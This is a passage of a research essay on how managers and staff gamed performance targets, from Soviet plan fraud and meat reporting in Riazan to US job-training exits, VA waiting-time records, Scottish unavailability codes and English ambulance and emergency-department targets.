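Suppose a clothing factory makes 1,000 coats a month, each with 30 rubles of cloth and 20 rubles of its own work. Its gross output is 50,000 rubles. If it switches to cloth costing 60 rubles, gross output rises to 80,000 although nobody has done more work. Net output subtracts the cloth, so the switch leaves it at 20,000. But a net measure can discourage efficiency. If a new machine halves the work in each coat, and the planners halve the credit for each coat to match, the factory has to make twice as many coats to report the same net output.

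CIA analysts found signs of such padding in the national figures. They compared the physical output of individual products with the plan and judged that factories could not possibly have met the overall plans that the government reported as fulfilled. They attributed part of the gap to counting the same output more than once and part to disguised inflation, in which factories set higher prices for new products and the increase counted as growth in the statistics. They thought this inflation was worst in machinery, where products are complex and hard to compare.

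The 1965 reform could have provided a comparison group, because enterprises moved to the new system in stages. But the Soviet economist N. Fedorenko warned in *Problems of Raising Efficiency* (1967) that a simple comparison would mislead, because the early results looked good partly because the best enterprises had gone first. That October, another Soviet writer, Birman, declared in *Profit Today* (1967) that fears about the product mix had proved unfounded. The article is weak evidence that factories had resisted the temptation to drop unprofitable goods, since it appeared in *Kommunist*, a party journal, and Harrison notes that Soviet censors selected what the press could publish to suit current policy.

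In 1979 the American specialist Gertrude Schroeder called the Soviet Union's repeated attempts to reform its economy a "treadmill of reforms". FEE's *Soviet Economic Reforms* (1990) lists attempts in 1957, 1965, 1974 and 1979, and by 1984 the government was testing another in five ministries. Hewett (1984) thought Schroeder's phrase apt but incomplete, because Western specialists were on the treadmill too, calling every year for reforms that either didn't happen or made no lasting difference.

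The treadmill of reforms is consistent with displacement, since each new indicator might have corrected one distortion and caused another. It is equally consistent with reforms that changed very little, and Hewett's description fits that explanation better. If a factory kept making heavy steel after 1965 because its superiors still cared mostly about tonnage, then nobody had effectively policed the old gaming, and the factory had no reason to switch to a new kind.

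### The 1946 decree and the party's files

Harrison's study uses court and party records that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. The records concern *pripiski*, or "add-ons", the fictional goods that managers included in their reports. State plans had legal force, so a false report was a crime as well as a breach of discipline.

On July 16, 1946, the government issued a secret decree against add-ons, which it called a "criminal, anti-state practice". The decree also criticised prosecutors and courts for leniency. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. In the first four months prosecutors charged 249 people and won convictions against 242. Most went to prison, and courts sentenced four to death.

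The campaign against false reports was small for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. Under a campaign against bribery that began the same year, courts sentenced more than 5,000 people during 1947. In 1948, they imprisoned more than 300,000 people for six years or longer under a new law on the theft of state property. The campaign against false reports was also brief. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was asking permission to stop sending monthly reports, because there were hardly any new cases and none concerned offences committed after the decree.

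Harrison has summaries of 59 of the trials. A second set of cases comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, who included most managers. Its files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and investigators considered 88 of the complaints substantiated.

The frauds were much larger than the émigrés' accounts suggest. They averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases, though percentages are available for only 10 trials and 29 party cases. The average party case cost the state nearly 1.7 million rubles, when a public employee earned between about 570 and 1,000 rubles a month. Small frauds may still have been far more common, since people were more likely to report large ones and officials were more likely to investigate them.

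Managers who lied about output seldom claimed much more than the plan required. In the 16 party cases that give the figure, the lowest false report was 100% of plan and the median was 100.9%, despite generous rewards for exceeding the plan. Harrison attributes this to the ratchet effect, since a higher claim would have raised the next plan's target. The figures also show a threshold effect, and both are well below the 105% in Bevan and Hood's saying about the wise director.

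### How managers covered a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party's cases by how the manager covered the shortfall and who could expose it. Some cases involve more than one method, and another 31 are too vague to classify.

| Method | How it filled the gap | Main risk | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Hidden reserves | An insider informs | 5 | 3% (one case) |
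| Coinsurance | Output borrowed from the next period with the buyer's consent | The buyer's own plan changes | 21 | 7% |
| Simple fraud | Inferior or fictional goods | The buyer complains | 15 | 17% |
| Joint venture | A scheme that fulfils the plans of both buyer and seller | Many others do the same | 23 | 18% |

Self-insurance was the safest method because the goods existed and no outsider had to keep quiet. A textile factory near Vladimir, for example, met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have. In all five recorded cases, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider exposed the deception while complaining about corruption, nepotism or some other abuse.

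Coinsurance depended on a partner. In 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, reported that it had completed its August plan on time, but it did not finish until September 15. At the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference by October 5. The factory reported success on October 2, but did not finish September's work until October 15. On October 6 the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. Workers who knew the factory hadn't earned the prize began to complain, which was probably how the party's investigator found out.

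Simple fraudsters had no plan to make up the shortfall and hoped nobody would notice in time. In 1960 Cheliabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished in the last days of the year. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. Angry residents made the fraud public. The Hoover Institution describes a bolder case from Penza province in the late 1950s, in which local officials sent Moscow more than a year of production reports from an unfinished factory.

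Some fraud was a joint venture that helped both buyer and seller meet their plans. In November 1960, farms in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, were short of potatoes. A state procurement office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons that they promised to deliver in spring, and paid them 340 rubles a ton. In spring the farms still had no potatoes, so they bought back the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper, the farms had sold potatoes and the office had bought and resold them, so both had fulfilled their plans. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the industrial east went without the potatoes.

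Other farms delivered goods that had already been sold once. In 1958 officials in Krasnyi Kholm, north-west of Moscow, sent farm agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then delivered these to the state as their own produce. Such a scheme can help one district meet its quota, but if every district tries it, the shops run out.

### Meat in Riazan

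In the Riazan affair, many districts tried to game their targets. At the end of 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which would require deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised very large increases. Khrushchev praised them in public, and leaders elsewhere made similar promises.

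At first the reported deliveries rose sharply. Farms slaughtered much of their stock, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed between provinces. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and the party disgraced other regional leaders, though it sent only a few people to trial. In May the government introduced a penalty of up to three years in prison for false accounting.

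Harrison argues that the lying was better than more slaughter. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, the reports would have been more accurate, but farms would have had fewer animals left to breed and consumers would have suffered more later. An audit that stopped false meat reports in 1959 but left Khrushchev's target in place might therefore have increased total harm. Nobody carried out such an audit, but the case resembles the hospital example, in which stricter checks on records lead to more queue-jumping.

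### Did managers change their methods?

One pattern in the party's files looks like displacement, as if the courts had driven managers out of borrowing and into more elaborate schemes. That conclusion may be too hasty. In 1943 and 1944 nearly all the cases involved coinsurance. Between 1947 and 1952, during and after the trials, self-insurance and simple fraud appeared, along with the first joint ventures. From 1957 to 1961 joint ventures replaced all the other types.

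The two kinds of fraud, however, mostly involved different managers in different industries. All but one of the 23 joint ventures were in agriculture, and none of the coinsurance cases were. Political pressure had probably moved from armaments during the war to food under Khrushchev, and the frauds that reached the files moved with it.

Sentencing patterns also count against the idea. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant in a trial added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest one. Managers who had learned from this should have conspired in smaller groups, but the average joint venture involved more than 12 people. However, the decree was secret and the trials were few, so many managers may never have learned what the courts punished most.

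Gaming may still have shifted within farming. Farming and food distribution accounted for 28 of the 59 summarised trials, so the crackdown did reach the countryside. But Harrison classifies only the party's cases by method, which leaves no record of the mix of farm frauds before the decree. No one counted output distortion alongside the trials either, so a frightened director who stopped inventing output and began making whatever was easiest would appear in these records only as a success for the prosecutors.

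The files are also too selective for a before-and-after comparison. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year and investigated about 1,000, but its plan fraud cases averaged about five a year over the whole period. About half of these cases came from the fifth of the population living closest to Moscow, whereas more than a third of the trials came from the fifth living farthest away. Harrison finds more very small and very large conspiracies, and fewer middling ones, than a standard statistical distribution would predict. He infers that middling groups were best at concealment. If so, managers who moved to a better-hidden method would no longer appear in the files.

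Nove assumed in 1956 that cheating was roughly constant from year to year. This "equal cheating" mattered to Western economists because constant exaggeration inflates the reported level of output but not its reported growth. If cheating stayed constant even through a crackdown, either the crackdown had no effect or other cheating fully replaced what it stopped. Harrison's data fit the assumption poorly, at least for large frauds. Cases peaked during the war, in 1952, and in 1960, and fell to zero or nearly so after each peak. The peaks probably reflect more fraud rather than more enforcement, because the average fraud grew larger when cases became more numerous, whereas a crackdown should bring in more minor offences. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about agriculture. Small frauds may have been as steady as Nove supposed, but hardly any reached the files.

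Harrison explains the waves mainly by imitation. Managers saw others make false claims without punishment and copied them, until so many did it that shortages exposed them. In his account, the crackdowns had little effect on which methods managers chose. His simple model of a single manager doesn't allow for displacement either, because the manager divides resources between production and deception, and a higher penalty for deception makes production more attractive.

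These sources give much better evidence that gaming persisted and was tolerated. The party settled four out of five of its cases with a transfer or something milder, and the punishment had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Superiors often shared the benefits of a good report, and the state had few experienced managers to spare. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that add-ons were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring. Labour law has a similar history. Filtzer's *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system* describes how managers and workers got round rules against absenteeism and leaving a job. The government then made the rules harsher and, in 1940, made both offences crimes. Workers continued to defy the law in large numbers during the war, despite a high risk of prosecution.

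The best Soviet support for displacement comes from a model informed by archival research. In *Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy*, Harrison and Kim (2001) model managers who could meet a ruble target through real output or hidden inflation. Managers who obtained extra resources through corruption produced more real output and relied less on hidden inflation, which gave planners a reason to tolerate corruption. The model also implies that if the government stopped managers from acquiring resources illegally but kept the same targets, hidden inflation would rise. Easing the targets was apparently no simple remedy either, since Harrison and Kim associate the looser plans of the 1970s with a spread of disloyal behaviour.

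## Case histories of repeated rule changes

Soviet planners changed their measures often, but the records rarely show whether they did so to stop a particular form of gaming. The records are fuller for American job training, American veterans' clinics and Scottish hospitals, where memos and audits date the new rules and describe how staff responded. All three histories seem broadly to follow a pattern in which an authority bans one trick and then meets another, but some of the steps don't fit it.

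### Job training and the official last day

The US Department of Labor began measuring the performance of its job-training centres in the last years of the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, which governed the programme before 1982. It looked at whether trainees had a job, and at what wage, on the day they officially left. Each centre chose that day, so it could avoid reporting a failure by keeping an unemployed trainee enrolled indefinitely. Courty and Marschke report that the department later observed that some trainees had stayed enrolled "for two or three years after last contact".

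The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up a programme in which centres had to remove anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. The department allowed 90 days to give centres time to find people work.

The new programme also gave money to centres that beat their standards. Courty and Marschke's *The JTPA Incentive System* (2011) puts the average award in 1987 at 7% of a centre's budget and the largest at 57%. A centre could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, though there is little evidence that many did.

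Centres used the 90 days to raise their reported employment rates. If a trainee had a job when the course ended, the centre usually closed the case at once, before the trainee could lose the job. If not, it waited until the trainee found work or the ninetieth day arrived. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had reported each trainee's status on the day training finished. With a drop of that size, a centre that reported 65% would have reported 52%.

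Some of that increase may reflect real success, since a trainee who finds work six weeks after a course has still found work. Courty and Marschke give two reasons for thinking that centres also timed trainees' exits to improve their measured results. First, every centre had some unemployed trainees still enrolled at the end of the year. Centres too far below their standard to reach it tended to remove these trainees then, as did centres far enough above it to absorb the failures, while those just above it kept them into the next year. Second, the centres that timed exits most carefully raised their trainees' earnings least, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff spending time on managing the caseload instead of on training. Another possible explanation is that weak centres had more need to time their exits.

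This first step is poor evidence of displacement. Holding an unemployed trainee for 90 days is the same tactic as holding one for three years, but the limit left less room for it, and Courty and Marschke think the employment rate probably became a better guide to performance. Nobody counted how many trainees the old centres had kept on their books, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The financial awards were also introduced at the same time as the limit, so they alone could explain any extra effort centres put into timing after 1982.

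### Three months later

The department next moved the measurement date from the day trainees left to three months later. It began to judge centres by whether trainees were working at that point, how much they earned, and how many weeks they had worked since leaving. In their earlier account, Courty and Marschke date this change to 1990. In their later one, they describe a slower transition, in which the department added the follow-up measures in 1988 and dropped the last exit-day outcome measures after 1992.

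The change was made mainly because congressional auditors had found that exit-day measures led centres to favour quick job placement over training with lasting effects (output distortion). The new measures also made it less useful to time exits, because a centre has less control over whether someone is working three months after leaving than on the last day.

In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed the staff of 13 centres by telephone. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions said that case managers had begun tracking trainees until the three months ended. One centre called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and arranged counselling and a job search for anyone out of work. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances. Case managers also pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. The administrators said that after that they offered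 no placement or counselling and did not contact the trainee again.

Some of these responses helped trainees. A person who loses a first job and gets help finding a second is better off, and the programme existed to provide that kind of help. Courty and Marschke accept that some of the support may have improved long-term prospects, but they doubt that childcare and transport subsidies did much for anyone's skills. Persuading an employer to delay a dismissal until week 14 improves the centre's figure and gives the trainee some extra wages, which is more than an unemployed trainee gained from staying enrolled for 90 days. Any effort that moved from timing exits to supporting trainees went to something less harmful, which Guerette would call benign displacement. The survey can't show how much moved, because the administrators answered mostly from memory and nobody had counted either activity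 before the change.

The department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee employed, which it had introduced to encourage efficiency. Officials had concluded that the measure discouraged longer courses, and companies that sold classroom training had lobbied for its removal. Awards depended on average results, not the number of people helped, so removing the cost measure gave centres more reason to enrol fewer people and spend more on each.

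Centres could also raise their averages by choosing applicants who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming. Opponents of the measures had predicted this before the programme began, so it was not a response to the later rule changes. Several states tried to counter it with their own measures. By 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke studied rewarded centres for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts and older workers. Mississippi paid centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets, which discouraged them from turning away difficult applicants and leaving the money unspent.

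The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which replaced the programme in 2000, extended the follow-up to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared trainees' earnings before and after training, so that a centre would gain less by enrolling people who already earned well. A known weakness of this comparison is that people tend to enter training when their earnings are temporarily low and would recover without help. A centre could therefore look effective by enrolling people when their earnings were lowest. In 2003, Courty and Marschke called the measures "new and unstudied", and it was not yet known whether centres did this.

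Courty and Marschke interpret the whole sequence of changes as officials learning from experience, as in their formal model. They acknowledge that they chose a few prominent changes out of many, and that politics or lobbying, such as the lobbying over the cost measure, could explain some of them. Their history shows officials repeatedly finding faults in a measure and changing it, but it contains no clear case in which stopping one form of gaming caused a more harmful one.

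### The veterans' memo

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs clinics and hospitals for veterans, set a goal in 1995 of seeing patients within 30 days. VA measured the wait for returning patients from the "desired date", the date the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. For new patients, it measured from the day a clerk created the appointment, according to a document in the lawsuit *Veterans for Common Sense et al v. Nicholson et al*. VA reported that it saw 96% of primary care patients within 30 days in 2006, according to the same document.

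Clerks could shorten both recorded waits without seeing patients sooner. For a returning patient, a clerk could look up the first free appointment and enter that day as the desired date, so the recorded wait was zero. For a new patient, a clinic could put the request in a drawer and create the appointment only when a free slot was near.

VA's inspector general had doubted the figures for years. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) lists 18 critical reports since 2005. For one in 2007, auditors checked 300 referrals to specialists and found that more than 180 patients should have been on a waiting list but weren't. VA replied that patients' preferences explained the differences, but conceded that it lacked the documents to prove it.

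On April 26, 2010, William Schoenhard, a senior VA health official, ordered the regional directors to find and eliminate what he called "gaming strategies". Schoenhard (2010), in *Inappropriate Scheduling Practices*, attached a list of more than a dozen practices, with advice on how to detect them. They included:

- booking no more than 30 days ahead and telling patients to call back later, much as some English GPs did;
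- keeping patients' names in a log book instead of on the official waiting list;
- entering the first free date as the desired date;
- recording a clinic's cancellation as the patient's, which restarted the wait;
- cancelling specialist referrals until the clinic had a free slot within 30 days.

A working group had compiled the list, but Schoenhard expected staff to adapt and cautioned that "new or modified gaming strategies may have emerged" since 2008.

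In fiscal year 2011, which began less than six months after the memo, VA cut the goal from 30 days to 14. It did so because clinics had reported seeing nearly everyone within 30 days, although Schoenhard had just told the regions that some clinics were gaming such figures. This resembles a ratchet, with false results raising the next year's target. Because the tighter goal came so soon after the ban, any new gaming after 2010 has two possible causes.

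### A ban that hardly took effect

Two years later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, tested how schedulers recorded dates by asking 19 of them at four medical centres how they would book hypothetical patients (*VA Health Care*, 2012). Twelve made at least one error that could have made a wait look shorter. Eight entered a new desired date after the clinic had cancelled an appointment, four checked for free slots before settling the desired date, and three changed it afterwards to fit the slots.

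Some of this was confusion, because VA's rules did not make clear whether the patient's wish or the doctor's should come first. GAO counted only errors that broke the rules under either interpretation. But staff at some clinics said they changed dates to meet the goals. At one specialist clinic, officials said new patients had to wait six to eight weeks, but that month's records showed every new patient being seen on the desired date. GAO cautioned that four centres could not represent the whole system.

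All three errors resemble practices on Schoenhard's list, so GAO's findings are evidence that the old gaming had survived. They don't show displacement, which requires the policed gaming to fall first. Weak enforcement helps explain why the old gaming survived. For fiscal year 2011, 109 of 144 medical centres certified that they fully complied with the scheduling policy, but headquarters did not penalise those that admitted they didn't. VA waived the certificate in May 2013. A year later its secretary, Eric Shinseki, told a Senate committee that he had not seen Schoenhard's memo, according to Military Times' *2010 VA memo targeted ‘inappropriate’ patient scheduling practices* (2014).

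The VA Office of Inspector General (2016) interviewed 58 current and former employees in Durham, North Carolina, in addition to the complainant. Several said that before 2010 they had learned to enter the next free date, and that they had since learned the correct method. One clerk said a nursing supervisor discouraged her when she tried to find a copy of the memo. Another had attended a class in June 2013 that taught the correct method. She said her supervisor then told her to go back to the old one, which the clinic was still using that December.

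To avoid notice, some staff in Texas may have changed how they falsified dates. A Department of Veterans Affairs report on clinics in San Antonio and Austin describes a lead clerk who altered desired dates for a few months in 2011 and 2012 so that waits fell within 14 days. She said a colleague once told her not to make the desired date the same as the appointment date, because it would look like "gaming the system". The colleague denied giving her lists of dates to change. Schoenhard had advised auditors to look for clinics with unusually short waits, so a false wait of a few days was less likely to draw attention than a false wait of zero. If the clerk's account is right, this is displacement on a very small scale, from one false date to a more plausible one.

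In San Antonio, a check for scheduling errors seems to have led staff to make new ones without intending to cheat. The scheduling software entered the booking date as the desired date unless a clerk changed it, so managers circulated lists of appointments where the two dates matched. One employee said staff corrected these entries by changing the desired date to the appointment date, which recorded no wait. Other staff said the lists had confused the clerks.

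### Phoenix

In Phoenix, Arizona, investigators compared the reported waits with the real ones. In 2013 Sharon Helman, the director of the Phoenix VA hospital, announced a "Wildly Important Goal" that every primary care doctor have a third-next available appointment within seven days. Managers count the third free slot because the first two may be last-minute cancellations. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on the result.

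The measure created an incentive for output distortion as well as misreporting. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) cites a scheduler who said that nurses and doctors had told staff to cancel appointments to open up slots. A manager noticed that one doctor was leaving most 8 a.m. slots empty, which made the doctor look available while patients waited.

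Between February and May 2013, the average time to the third-next available appointment for new patients fell from 111 days to about 18. The hospital was introducing an electronic waiting list, and schedulers admitted that they had held new patients' requests instead of booking them. By August the average was about 12 days, and about 1,200 veterans were on the list without an appointment. When Helman's office celebrated the progress in July, an analyst at the hospital objected that patients were waiting 6 to 20 weeks for someone to create their appointment. The analyst added that under the old system these patients could at least have used some other services while they waited.

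Helman then changed the goal to match regional and national ones. The new goal was to see more than 40% of new patients within 14 days of the creation of their appointment. Schedulers had been holding requests since the spring, before the change, so the new goal did not start the practice. But holding requests helped meet it, because the time before an appointment was created did not count toward the 14 days.

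The inspector general used patients' records to find when each patient had first asked for care, then compared the true waits with the reported ones.

| Measure at Phoenix | Reported | Inspector general's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| Average wait of 226 new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |

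The error for new patients came mostly from delay before anyone created the appointment, while the error in the seven-day figure came mostly from false desired dates. In both cases, staff had changed the measure's starting date. At least a quarter of the 226 new patients had received some care while they waited, for instance in the emergency department. Among a wider group of 3,409 patients, investigators found 28 cases of clinically significant delay. Six of the 28 patients had died, though the inspector general could not conclude that delay had caused the deaths.

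### The national audit and after

Shinseki ordered a national audit, and VA staff visited clinics in May and June 2014. According to a Department of Veterans Affairs summary, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had instructed them to enter a different date from the one the veteran wanted. Some newspapers and broadcasters described this as an instruction to falsify records, but the Associated Press (2014) noted that a different date could sometimes have been appropriate. The auditors concluded that clinics had never had enough staff to meet the 14-day target. By the reasoning of the hospital example, policing should shift the most gaming elsewhere when honest work is very difficult, as it was here.

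Shinseki resigned, and VA dropped the 14-day goal. The practices banned in 2010 were still widespread in 2014. The inspector general, who had opened investigations at 93 sites, reported that many of the schemes in use matched those in the 2010 memo.

VA kept changing how it measured waits. For new patients, it has moved the start of the wait back and forth between two dates, each with its own weakness.

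| Period | Start of a new patient's wait | How a clinic could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2006 and 2010 | Creation of the appointment | Delay creating it |
| Fiscal year 2012 | Desired date | Enter the first free date |
| 2013 to November 2014 | Creation of the appointment | Delay creating it |
| From December 2014 | Preferred date | Enter the first free date |

The 2012 row is based on GAO, the 2013 practice on the Phoenix inquiry, and the last change on the Department of Veterans Affairs' *2014 Patient Access Data Archive*. VA officials had reasons for preferring each date. The computer records the creation date automatically, so clerks can't mistype it, but that date ignores when the patient wants to come. The desired date reflects the patient's wishes, but only if the clerk enters them honestly. Switching from one date to the other removes one way to game the wait time and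 restores another.

If displacement were strong, false desired dates should have become more common when waits were measured from the desired date, and held requests should have become more common when waits were measured from the creation date. Nobody counted both through all four periods, so the prediction remains untested.

GAO reported in 2016 that scheduling errors still distorted VA's waiting-time data, which VA officials blamed on confused clerks and an out-of-date policy. GAO had followed 180 newly enrolled veterans at six medical centres. The 120 who had received care waited an average of 22 to 71 days, depending on the centre, according to Federal News Network's *GAO’s veteran wait time reports differ vastly from VA’s*. VA was then reporting that nearly 97% of veterans got an appointment within 30 days. The two figures cover different groups and count from different days, so the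 gap between them does not measure gaming. VA opened a public website of waiting times in 2017, and GAO later told Congress that it was still concerned about the data, as Health Data Management's *GAO calls into question reliability of VA wait-time data* reports.

Gaming could also have shifted to specialist referrals. In 2014 a GAO analyst, Debra Draper, said that preliminary work had found 1.5 million referrals more than 90 days old that VA had closed without explanation. Many may have been duplicates or requests that no longer mattered. Any gaming of this kind would not have been new, because Schoenhard had already listed cancelled referrals among the banned practices in 2010.

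### Scotland's unavailable patients

Scottish hospitals used to give some patients an "availability status code", for example because they had asked to postpone treatment or had missed an appointment. These patients stayed on the waiting list but lost the government's guarantee of a maximum wait. Critics called this a hidden waiting list, and the government withdrew the codes at the start of 2008. The use of a substitute then increased greatly.

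Under the new rules these patients kept the guarantee, but a hospital could stop the clock while a patient was unavailable for medical reasons or for social ones, such as a holiday. English hospitals had made similar adjustments to their own lists. In 2011 it emerged that NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh and the surrounding area, had marked patients as unavailable after they turned down short-notice offers of treatment in England.

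Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, reviewed waiting lists across Scotland in *Management of patients on NHS waiting lists* (2013). It found that the share of waiting inpatients marked as socially unavailable rose from about 11% in 2008 to just over 30% in mid-2011, then fell at around the time the Lothian case became public. The auditors identified only a small number of clearly improper entries, but many hospital computer systems recorded changes too poorly for the auditors to tell manipulation from error or a legitimate request.

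Patients' holidays are unlikely to have nearly tripled in three years, so hospitals must have changed how they used the code, though not necessarily to game the target. Staff may have recorded unavailability more thoroughly as they learned the new system. The government was also shortening the maximum wait during those years, which would have given hospitals more reason to stop the clock even if they had kept the old codes. The rise began from a low level after the withdrawal and continued for years, which fits growing pressure at least as well as a direct switch from one code to the other.

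This case is still the strongest evidence of displacement among the three histories, because the old and new codes served nearly the same purpose and the old one disappeared. A displacement ratio cannot be calculated, because Audit Scotland's percentages count every use of the new code, proper or not, and there is no matching count of how often hospitals had abused the old one. The change also applied to every Scottish health board at once, so there was no comparison group.

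### What the order of events can settle

Dates are most useful for ruling out displacement. If a practice was common before a ban, the ban didn't create it, though it may have made it more common. Cream-skimming in job training, held requests in Phoenix, and most of the schemes that VA's inspector general found in 2014 were already common before the later rules. Someone who started with the records from 2010 or 2013 could mistake any of them for a response to the latest rule.

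Investigators' methods probably make displacement look rarer than it is. The inspector general used Schoenhard's list to look for schemes four years later, so a clinic that had invented one not on the list was more likely to escape notice. Whistleblowers, who tend to report practices they already know are forbidden, led investigators to many of the sites. In Phoenix, VA had also left some of the computer's audit controls switched off, which limited what investigators could reconstruct.

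The choice of cases has the opposite effect, because a ban that works isn't followed by a second scandal or memo and so seldom becomes a case history. These three programmes attracted attention because their problems kept returning. They can show that repeated gaming happens, but not what share of rule changes lead to it.

The Phoenix inquiry came close to showing how much of the gaming shifted. It used samples to measure how much two kinds of false date distorted the figures in the same clinics and year. If VA had drawn similar samples before the 2010 memo, and had enforced the ban in some regions before others, it could have calculated the shift.

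## English hospital targets compared with independent measures

In the early 2000s the English health service ranked its hospitals largely by whether they met waiting-time targets, and some managers of hospitals that failed lost their jobs. Researchers can compare the hospitals' figures with patient surveys, death records and results from Scotland, which did not adopt this system. These comparisons give a fair idea of how much of the reported improvement was real. They are less useful for judging whether hospitals switched from one kind of gaming to another, because auditors policed only a few methods and rarely checked what hospitals did next.

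### The star ratings

In 2001 the Department of Health began giving each hospital trust, the NHS body that runs one or more hospitals, an annual rating of zero to three stars. It added ambulance services in 2002 and other trusts in 2003, and stopped the ratings after 2005. Each rating used about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mostly on waiting times, decided which trusts failed. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how ambulance services were penalised in 2004–05. A service got no penalty points if it reached at least 75% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes, two if it reached 65 to 74%, and six, enough for zero stars, if it reached less than 65%.

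In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with zero stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

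Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By April to June 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were using A&E. In March 2001, some 42,000 patients had been waiting more than a year for admission to hospital, according to the National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS*. Two years later, England reported almost none, while 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long. Scotland's true share was probably higher, because its published figures left out patients with availability status codes.

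### Ambulance calls recorded at eight minutes

The ambulance target applied to category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening. Bevan and Hamblin also give results for less urgent category B and C calls, which counted less in the ratings or not at all. The table shows how many services met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
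|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) (key target) | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes (minor target until 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

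Services improved most where failure had the worst consequences for them. The decline in the third row could be output distortion, if services kept ambulances free for category A calls and let other patients wait. But the government wanted ambulances to reach life-threatening cases first, so some of this shift served the target's purpose.

Misreporting also helped some services meet the eight-minute target. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, plotted how many calls each service had answered at each response time. In accurate records, the number falls gradually as times get longer. In about a third of services, it dropped sharply just after eight minutes because staff had "corrected" slower times. The inspectors used the number of calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared the prediction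 with the recorded number. They also had to rule out innocent explanations. One service had a spike at every minute because staff often entered times by hand and rounded them.

The inspectors estimated that the worst corrections had added at most 6 percentage points to a service's result, while some services had improved by up to 20 points. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from corrections, but this test detects only one kind of gaming. A service that started the clock late would shorten all its recorded times without producing a sudden drop at eight minutes. Services also decided for themselves which calls were category A, and the share ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which would have made rural patients wait longer while keeping the records accurate.

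The commission published these findings in 2003, and later audits give some idea of what happened next. In 2006 the health department reported that six of 31 services had misrecorded response times. Some started the clock late, some failed to synchronise their clocks, and some changed a call's category after the job was done. In 2007 the Audit Commission, which audited local health bodies, found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Wiltshire had been one of the worst offenders in the earlier study and had changed its leadership at least twice since.

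Wiltshire's staff kept using the old method. The changes of category look more like displacement, since the inspectors had found firm evidence of that practice at only one service, where it had stopped. But staff at many services had alleged it at the time, so the 2006 auditors may only have confirmed an old practice. Policing was also weak. A 2005 government review redefined when the clock should start, but it did not clarify which calls were life-threatening or recommend any checks for gaming.

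### Four hours in the emergency department

A&E departments had more ways to meet their target, because a hospital has many other patients and staff to move around. Bevan and Hood collected the following practices from inspections, surveys and a study of waiting times:

- Departments brought in extra staff for the period in which the government measured performance.
- Hospitals cancelled planned operations for the same period.
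- Patients waited in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a separate target that emergency patients should reach a bed within 12 hours of admission.

The study of waiting times also found that departures from A&E peaked at four hours, though less sharply than ambulance times peaked at eight minutes. Patients seen during the measured weeks did get faster care, but those weeks were not typical of the rest of the year. Holding patients in ambulances outside A&E was worse, because it hid their wait and kept the ambulances from answering other calls. This could help a hospital meet its target while making it harder for the ambulance service to meet its own.

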